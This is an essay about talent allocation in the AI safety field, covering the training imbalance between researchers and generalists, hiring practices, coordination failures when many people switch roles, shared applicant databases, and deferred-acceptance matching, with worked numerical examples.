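*AI safety undervalues founders*, by a founder who helped to build MATS, argues that prestige, pay and access to good offices and advisers in AI safety go mainly to researchers, so someone who could either do research or found an organisation has little reason to take the risk of founding one. The founders whom the field does admire mostly do research themselves. In most industries, by contrast, people who start or run organisations earn more and have more prestige than the specialists they employ.

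The founder admits a personal interest in the question and has less evidence than they would like. A commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* thought that founding an organisation already carried considerable status, at least once the organisation had some momentum. The commenter also worried about loudly promoting founding to junior people, who would have to make hard judgements every week without a mentor and often without learning whether they had been right. If the commenter is right, raising the status of founders would help only if experienced people responded, and junior people may respond most.

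### Training that leads to research

Kairos and Constellation, an AI safety centre in Berkeley, run a three-month programme called the Generator Residency. Its organisers think generalists are now harder to find than researchers. They projected that about 20 research fellowships would train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, while seven programmes for other work, such as journalism, communications, founding companies and placements in government, would train about 300.

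Both numbers are rough. The larger one relies partly on private information and on extrapolation from records that stop in late 2024. It includes policy research fellowships, such as the one at GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), although people sometimes quote it as a count of technical researchers. It probably also counts some people twice, because it includes both MATS and SPAR, a mentoring programme that Kairos runs, and a newcomer may go through SPAR and then MATS.

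The imbalance in training is also less striking given the existing ratio of jobs. The organisers believe that a few thousand people do AI safety research and a few hundred do other work, which is close to the seven or eight research fellows trained for each person in another role. The number of qualified applicants per vacancy, dozens for research and often none for generalist posts, is better evidence that training is lopsided. Programmes that train people in the field's existing proportions won't correct that shortage.

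A newcomer can add to the imbalance even if they correctly choose the path with the highest expected output. Suppose someone would produce 6 units in operations and 4 in research. A research fellowship would give them a 50% chance of a research job, but operations has no equivalent programme, so their chance of a job there is 10%. Their expected output is 2 units in research and 0.6 in operations, so they should apply for the fellowship. If an operations programme raised their chance of a job there to 40%, their expected output in operations would be 2.4 units, and they should choose operations.

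Training more researchers doesn't ensure that employers can take them on. Employers told MATS that they lacked senior people to supervise juniors. According to *AI safety undervalues founders*, MATS fellowship applications grow 1.8-fold a year, while the number of working researchers grows only 1.25-fold. If both rates continued for three years, the number of applicants per working researcher would triple.

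### Hiring people you know

Hiring through personal connections excludes outsiders, but each employer who does it may have good reasons. Suppose 400 strangers apply for a post and 20 of them would be good at it. Reading each application for five minutes takes about 33 hours. If this picks out 70% of the good applicants and wrongly passes 10% of the others, 52 people get through, of whom 14, or 27%, are good. If a trusted colleague can name five people, and about half of such recommendations turn out well, each of the five is more likely to be good than a stranger who passed.

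The strangers include far more good people, but the employer needs another test to find them. A work sample as accurate as the first reading would leave about 14 people, about 10 of them good (72%). That exceeds the 60% needed in the earlier example, where a bad hire did more harm than a good hire did good. But the employer would have to mark 52 work samples, and a small organisation with one vacancy may prefer to hire through people it knows.

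Real employers face worse odds than these. One told the interviewers that 670 people applied for a single post. Another found that candidates with impressive records in operations did surprisingly badly in work trials. Language models have made hiring harder, because applicants can now use them to write a CV that fits any job description. One recruiter met people who couldn't talk about the experience listed on their own CVs.

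Employers also disagree about what they want, so an outsider may be rejected by one organisation for seeming uncommitted and by the next for lacking experience. Five people involved in hiring described questions about values that mostly tested whether a candidate knew the community's events, programmes and vocabulary. Someone with more than 20 years in public health reported being told that former government employees were too rigid and rule-bound for AI safety, although public health workers often have to act quickly on poor information. Seven interviewees wanted better feedback, since many candidates never find out why they were rejected.

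References can also mislead through what 80,000 Hours calls an information cascade. If you hear something bad about Bob and pass your impression on to Cate, David may hear it from both of you and conclude that two people have independently found fault with Bob. Praise spreads in the same way, and according to the philosopher Amanda Askell it tends to benefit people who resemble existing members. Employers can guard against information cascades by asking each person who gives a reference what they saw for themselves.

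### When people disagree about what helps

A community whose members disagree about which jobs do good would struggle to allocate people well, even with perfect information. In AI safety, the sharpest disagreement is over working at the companies that build the most advanced systems. One commenter on *Talent needs in technical AI safety* argued that the fewer safety-minded people want to work at OpenAI, the stronger the case for any one of them to join. The reply was that junior staff can change almost nothing there, that their presence helps the company, and that they could do useful work elsewhere.

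The first argument relies on diminishing returns, so it works only if the first few safety-minded employees achieve something. If a company ignores all of them, being the only one is no advantage.

Such disagreements can leave both sides worse off by their own standards. Suppose Ivo thinks that doing safety work at an AI company is worth 6 units and that campaigning against the company does 4 units of harm. Jun thinks the campaigning is worth 6 units and the safety work does 4 units of harm. Both think that working for an independent group that tests models is worth 4 units. The table shows the total value each of them assigns to their two careers.

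| | Jun campaigns | Jun tests models |
|---|---|---|
| Ivo joins the company | Ivo 2, Jun 2 | Ivo 10, Jun 0 |
| Ivo tests models | Ivo 0, Jun 10 | Ivo 8, Jun 8 |

Whatever Jun does, Ivo's total is 2 units higher if he joins the company, and Jun is in the same position with campaigning. If both follow this reasoning, each believes they have achieved 2 units in total instead of a possible 8. They can escape this prisoner's dilemma by agreeing that both will test models, but each has to trust the other to keep the agreement for years.

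80,000 Hours recommends compromising as a general habit. By this reasoning, someone should choose an option worth 10 units to them and 30 to others over one worth 11 to them and 10 to others. It also says people should avoid actions that many others in the community consider harmful, unless they have very strong reasons. This is good advice when a few people hold an unusual view, but it doesn't help much when there are many thoughtful people on both sides.

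The disagreement extends to training. A commenter asked Kairos how it would keep its trainees from helping AI companies move faster, and imagined a programme that trains one capabilities researcher, who makes AI more powerful, for every safety researcher. If the world has 900 capabilities researchers and 100 safety researchers, and the programme adds 100 of each, the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers falls from 9:1 to 5:1, but AI progress also speeds up. Whether someone welcomes this depends on whether they think safety needs to catch up or the world needs more time. A university organiser who defended Kairos thought that even training one capabilities researcher per safety researcher was probably worthwhile, and that the actual ratio was much better.

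### Citizenship and location

Some people who would be good at policy work can't do it because they lack the required citizenship or can't live in Washington or Brussels, so their policy scores in the allocation table are zero. If Ana lacked the citizenship for the policy post, the best total for her, Ben and Cho would fall from 21 to 17.

National restrictions on hiring also create shortages that the totals hide. Suppose Washington has 10 policy vacancies and 4 eligible candidates, while Brussels has 3 vacancies and 9 eligible candidates. Across the field there are 13 vacancies and 13 candidates, but employers can fill only 7 posts, leaving 6 candidates without one. A survey that asked leaders everywhere whether they needed policy staff would encourage Europeans to train for jobs that only Americans can take.

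Location matters outside government too. The Generator Residency takes place in Berkeley and runs only once a year, according to Gen Stream, a programme for generalists in London. Some employers ask candidates to do a trial of several days at the office, which is difficult for anyone who needs a visa or can't take time off.

### A hundred readers and ten vacancies

Suppose 100 researchers read that 10 operations posts are empty. If they all leave research to apply, there will be 90 more applicants than posts. Each may have been right that one more operations worker was worth more than one more researcher, but assumed that the others would stay in research.

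If each reader instead switches with a probability of 0.1, the average number who switch is 10, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3. About three times in four, between 7 and 13 people switch. On average, just over one post stays empty and just over one person finds no post. This is far better than having 90 people too many, but the readers have to know how many others are reading. If there are 300 readers, about 30 will switch for the 10 posts.

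Random switching also works badly for a single post. If 100 people each apply with probability 0.01, there is a 37% chance that nobody does. 80,000 Hours describes a similar problem among donors, who each hold back in the hope that somebody else will fill a charity's funding gap, so the charity takes much longer than it should to raise the money.

Choosing switchers at random also ignores how much each person would lose. Suppose the 100 readers' losses from leaving research are spread evenly from 0 to 9 units. Ten random switchers would lose 45 units in total, on average. If only those who would lose less than 0.9 units switch, about 10 people still move, but they lose only about 4.5 units in total. The 0.9 threshold acts as a shadow price, but readers can only guess whether their own loss is below it.

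Training makes overshooting worse because people commit years before they see what others have done. Suppose each reported vacancy draws 1.8 people into training, and each surplus worker later drives 1.8 people away. Ten vacancies then lead to a surplus of 8 workers, a shortage of about 6, and a surplus of about 5, and the swings keep shrinking. If both figures are 2.5, the first surplus is 15, the next shortage is more than 22, and the swings keep growing.

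Richard Freeman described a cycle like this among American engineers in 1976. High starting salaries drew students into engineering, they graduated together about four years later, and the resulting glut lowered salaries and discouraged the next students. Jaewoo Ryoo and Sherwin Rosen re-examined the engineering market in 2004 and found that students looked further ahead than Freeman's account assumes, so the booms and busts probably came more from swings in demand. AI safety workers have less information than engineering students, who can see salaries fall, but they have the advantage that many of their programmes last a few months instead of four years.

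The AI safety field may now be a test of this. Kairos reports a "major redirection" of training towards generalists since April 2026. MATS has opened a track for founders and field-builders, other organisations have piloted programmes such as Gen Stream, and many more people have begun to leave research for generalist work. Meanwhile, applications to SPAR rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months, though Kairos says the number of strong applicants grew more slowly.

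It is too early to say whether this will produce a surplus of generalists. The first Generator cohort had only 27 people, in a field of several thousand. But some of the demand for generalists comes from the programmes that train and place newcomers. Kairos had three staff in January 2026, has 12 now and wants 18 by the end of the year. Eight of the ten jobs it is advertising involve running training, events, an incubator or job placement. Its $50 million from Coefficient Giving is meant to last two years. If funding for such programmes slows in 2028, the field will need fewer staff for them at a time when more people know how to run them.

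### Job boards and advisers

Job boards help people who don't know which jobs exist. When the effective altruism community had about 100 people, news of a vacancy spread by word of mouth. 80,000 Hours set up its board in 2017, after the community had grown too large for that. It argues that such services become more valuable as a community grows, since making 1,000 people 1% more effective is like adding 10 people.

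But a job board shows everyone the same ten vacancies, so it can cause the overshooting as easily as prevent it. An employer could reduce this risk with little effort by showing how many applicants so far meet the basic requirements.

An adviser who sees many candidates can prevent overshooting by suggesting operations to the 15 people who would give up least and then stopping. Several organisations have begun to work this way. GovAI says in a job advertisement, *Talent Program Manager*, that others across AI governance ask it to recommend candidates, and that it wants an overview of who is in the field and what each person is best at. Constellation's *Talent Fellows / Contractors* advertises for people to review more than 10,000 applications, using interviews, code reviews and reference calls, and match the best candidates to safety organisations.

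These advisers can compare people across roles, which neither a single applicant nor a single employer can do. But if most organisations rely on the same few advisers, a candidate whom those advisers misjudge has nowhere else to go, and an adviser's mistaken belief about which roles matter will affect hundreds of careers at once. 80,000 Hours says that, in general, a few decision-makers coordinate more easily, but averaging the judgements of many people is usually more accurate. It says it would be happy to see other organisations offer career advice.

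### Sharing what employers learn about applicants

Programmes throw away a lot of what they learn about applicants when they reject them. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* examines rejection letters from more than 20 organisations, most of which told applicants to reapply. It divides rejected applicants into several groups, including those who only just missed a place, those who need more training, and those who applied to the wrong kind of programme. Advice to reapply suits some of them, but it doesn't help a promising policy researcher who applied to a technical fellowship. ML4Good, which runs introductory courses, has seven versions of its rejection letter for different cases, and invites overqualified applicants to teach instead.

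The writer also suggests passing near misses directly to other programmes or recording them in a shared database. Kairos is building such a database, called Talent Commons, and testing it with MATS and Constellation. Candidates consent to being included, and can see, add to or delete their records. In the example with 400 applicants, four employers who each marked 52 work samples could share the results, so a small organisation could find the 10 good strangers without marking any itself.

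Sharing verdicts is riskier than sharing evidence. If three employers each have a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a good candidate, and they judge independently, the chance that all three do so is under 3%. If all of them rely on one shared rating, the chance is 30%. The database would then cause the same kind of cascade as gossip, but with more authority. Its users could avoid most of this by storing the work sample or the mentor's detailed comments and letting each employer form its own view.

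The writer on rejections has other doubts. Programmes may not trust one another's judgement, staff may lack the time to sort people, and data protection law may limit what they can share. A database of applicants also omits people who never apply. The public health worker with 20 years' experience won't appear in it unless someone first persuades them that AI safety has a place for them.

### New training tracks

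New tracks aim to reduce the imbalance in training, and they give people without research records some way to prove themselves. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes the projects of the first Generator cohort. One resident spent the summer as chief of staff to the founder of a new organisation, mostly recruiting for it. Two organised a three-day workshop for experienced professionals considering a move into the field. Two others planned an eight-day course in Washington for 15 technical people interested in policy.

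A three-month residency can't give people the experience that employers say they lack most. A graduate who has run a conference is easier to assess than one who hasn't, but still can't take over as head of operations at an organisation of 50 people. One resident is training people who already work as supervisors, which may do more to ease the shortage of supervisors than any other resident's project. He interviewed more than 10 managers at AI safety organisations, who typically had no training when they took on the role, and is testing a series of workshops for them.

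Nobody has good evidence on how much any of these programmes achieves. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* audited 17 of them and found that none had published a comparison group or a follow-up of rejected applicants. Those that estimated what would have happened without the programme had only asked their participants. Kairos counts about 80 people who took full-time jobs in AI safety after its programmes, and believes that many would not have done so without it, partly because they had dealt with no other organisation. Some might still have found another way in. A programme could test this by comparing the last few people it accepted with the first few it turned away, and a shared database of narrowly rejected applicants would make the study much cheaper.

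### Matching everyone at once

Applicants and employers could also submit their preferences to a central body that makes all the matches at once. Since the 1950s, a clearing house has placed newly qualified American doctors in hospital training posts this way. It uses a version of deferred acceptance, which the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Each applicant applies to their first choice. Each employer provisionally keeps the applicants it likes best, up to the number of places it has, and rejects the rest. Rejected applicants apply to their next choice, and an employer may drop someone it was keeping if it prefers a new applicant. The process stops when every applicant either has a place or has run out of choices.

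The result is stable, meaning that no applicant and employer would both prefer each other to the matches they got. That protects people from the early offers and broken promises that the doctors faced before, but it doesn't maximise impact. Suppose that Ana, Ben and Cho each rank the jobs by how much they would produce in them, employers rank candidates by how much each would produce, and Cho ranks policy just ahead of operations.

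1. All three apply for research, and the employer keeps Ana.
2. Ben and Cho apply for policy, and the employer keeps Cho, who would produce 4 there to Ben's 3.
3. Ben takes operations.

The total is 10 + 4 + 2 = 16, compared with 21 for the best allocation. The match is stable because Ana and the research employer both got their first choice.

The same method reaches 21 if Ana ranks policy first, because Ben then gets research and Cho, whom both other employers reject, ends up in operations. So central matching can carry out a good plan if applicants already know that the group needs Ana in policy, but it doesn't provide that information.

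Timing is also an obstacle. The doctors' posts all start at the same time of year, while AI safety organisations hire whenever they have money and a vacancy. Seasonal fellowships would be easier to match, and Kairos hopes its database will eventually support a single application system for research programmes.

A planner who wanted the highest total impact would need to set aside people's preferences and fill in the allocation table. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that planners can't gather the knowledge this takes, because it is scattered in small parts among many people. With 3,000 people and 200 jobs, the AI safety table would have 600,000 entries. Small errors could matter even with only Ana, Ben and Cho, because putting Ana in policy and Ben in research beats the reverse by only 4 units. A planner who was wrong by a little over 1 unit on each of the four figures involved could choose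 the wrong arrangement.

People would also have reason to mislead the planner. In deferred acceptance, applicants can't get a better job by lying about which ones they prefer. But a planner who assigns people by ability has to ask them, or their friends, what they are good at. If Ana would rather do research, she can get assigned to it by claiming to be bad at everything else.
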